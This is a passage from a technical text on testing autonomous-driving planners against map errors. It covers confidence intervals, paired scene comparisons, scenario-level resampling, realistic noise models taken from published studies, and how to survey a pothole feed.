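A small number of runs gives only a rough estimate of a planner's success rate. If a planner succeeds in ten runs out of ten, its true success rate could still be as low as 74%, because a planner with that rate would succeed ten times in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). For seven successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval is about 35% to 93%. The CARLA pothole test had ten runs per condition, so it could detect the large drop in potholes hit but not a moderate change in success rate.

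Rare events need many more runs. If there are no collisions in 300 independent scenes, the true rate could still be 1%.

Testing both maps on the same scenes makes the comparison more sensitive, because scenes with the same outcome under both maps no longer add uncertainty. Suppose a planner succeeds in 80 of 100 scenes with the correct map and 70 of 100 with the damaged one. If the maps were tested on different scenes, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 10% of the time. If they were tested on the same scenes, and the damage turned 12 successes into failures and 2 failures into successes, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time.

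The moments within one drive are not independent, however. Pei and colleagues evaluated 112,840 planning moments from only about 1,100 scenarios, repeated with five trained versions of the planner. To estimate the uncertainty, they resampled whole scenarios 10,000 times, keeping both methods' results for each scenario together. If all 100 or so moments from a scenario gave the same result, treating them as independent would make the margin of error about ten times too small.

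With this pairing, they could detect small effects. The drop of 0.18 points in the chosen trajectories' score, described earlier, had a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.34. The average difference should not be the only result reported, because a map error can have no effect in most scenes and be disastrous in a few. Also reporting results for the worst 5% of scenes would show these failures.

### Realistic error sizes

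A planner's break-even error is useful only if the engineer knows how large the errors in the real map are, so the noise in a test should be based on measurements where possible. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) did this for object detections in nuPlan. It compared objects detected during a drive with more accurate ones computed afterwards, and used the differences to set the size of the noise. This noise lowered the closed-loop score of a learned planner, UrbanDriver, from 0.67 to 0.64. A version trained with the noise fell only from 0.60 to 0.59, but it scored lower than the original both with and without noise, so a small drop is not enough reason to prefer a planner.

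Real map errors can be less harmful than artificial ones. *NavMapFusion* first aligned its navigation maps with the road by hand. Using the original, unaligned maps instead lowered accuracy only from 26.6 to 26.0. A model trained on the unaligned maps scored 26.5 with unaligned maps and 26.8 with aligned ones. For that system, a test with random shifts of several metres would greatly exaggerate the effect of ordinary misalignment.

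The kind of error has to be realistic too. *M3TR* (2024) points out that independent noise at each point is a poor model of an outdated map, because a road crew moves or removes whole lines. Such noise is better suited to a map the car has built from its own sensors. Real map changes are rare in public datasets, which also do not mark exactly which points changed, so the researchers removed whole types of map feature instead. For maps built from sensors, *From Fragments to Global Maps* (2026) combines duplicate lines, broken or shortened lines, independent noise, and smooth distortions that move neighbouring points together.

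For a feed of potholes or roadworks, an engineer would need to measure how far the marks are from the real hazards, how many marks have no hazard, how many hazards have no mark, and how long the feed takes to add a mark when a hazard appears and remove it when the hazard is gone. Checking only the marked places would miss any hazard the feed omits, so the engineer would also have to survey randomly chosen streets.

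The survey also has to be large enough to support the decision. If 15 of 20 marks are real, the true share could be from 51% to 91%, so it may or may not exceed the two thirds needed in the pothole scene. If 90 of 100 are real, the range is 82% to 95%, well above the threshold.

With these measurements, the experimenter can copy whole patterns of error from the feed into the test scenes, so that neighbouring errors stay together. The severity levels are then the measured displacements multiplied by 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. If the break-even error is three times the measured size, the feed should still help when it is somewhat worse than usual. If the break-even error is half the measured size, the planner would do better without the feed until the positions improve.
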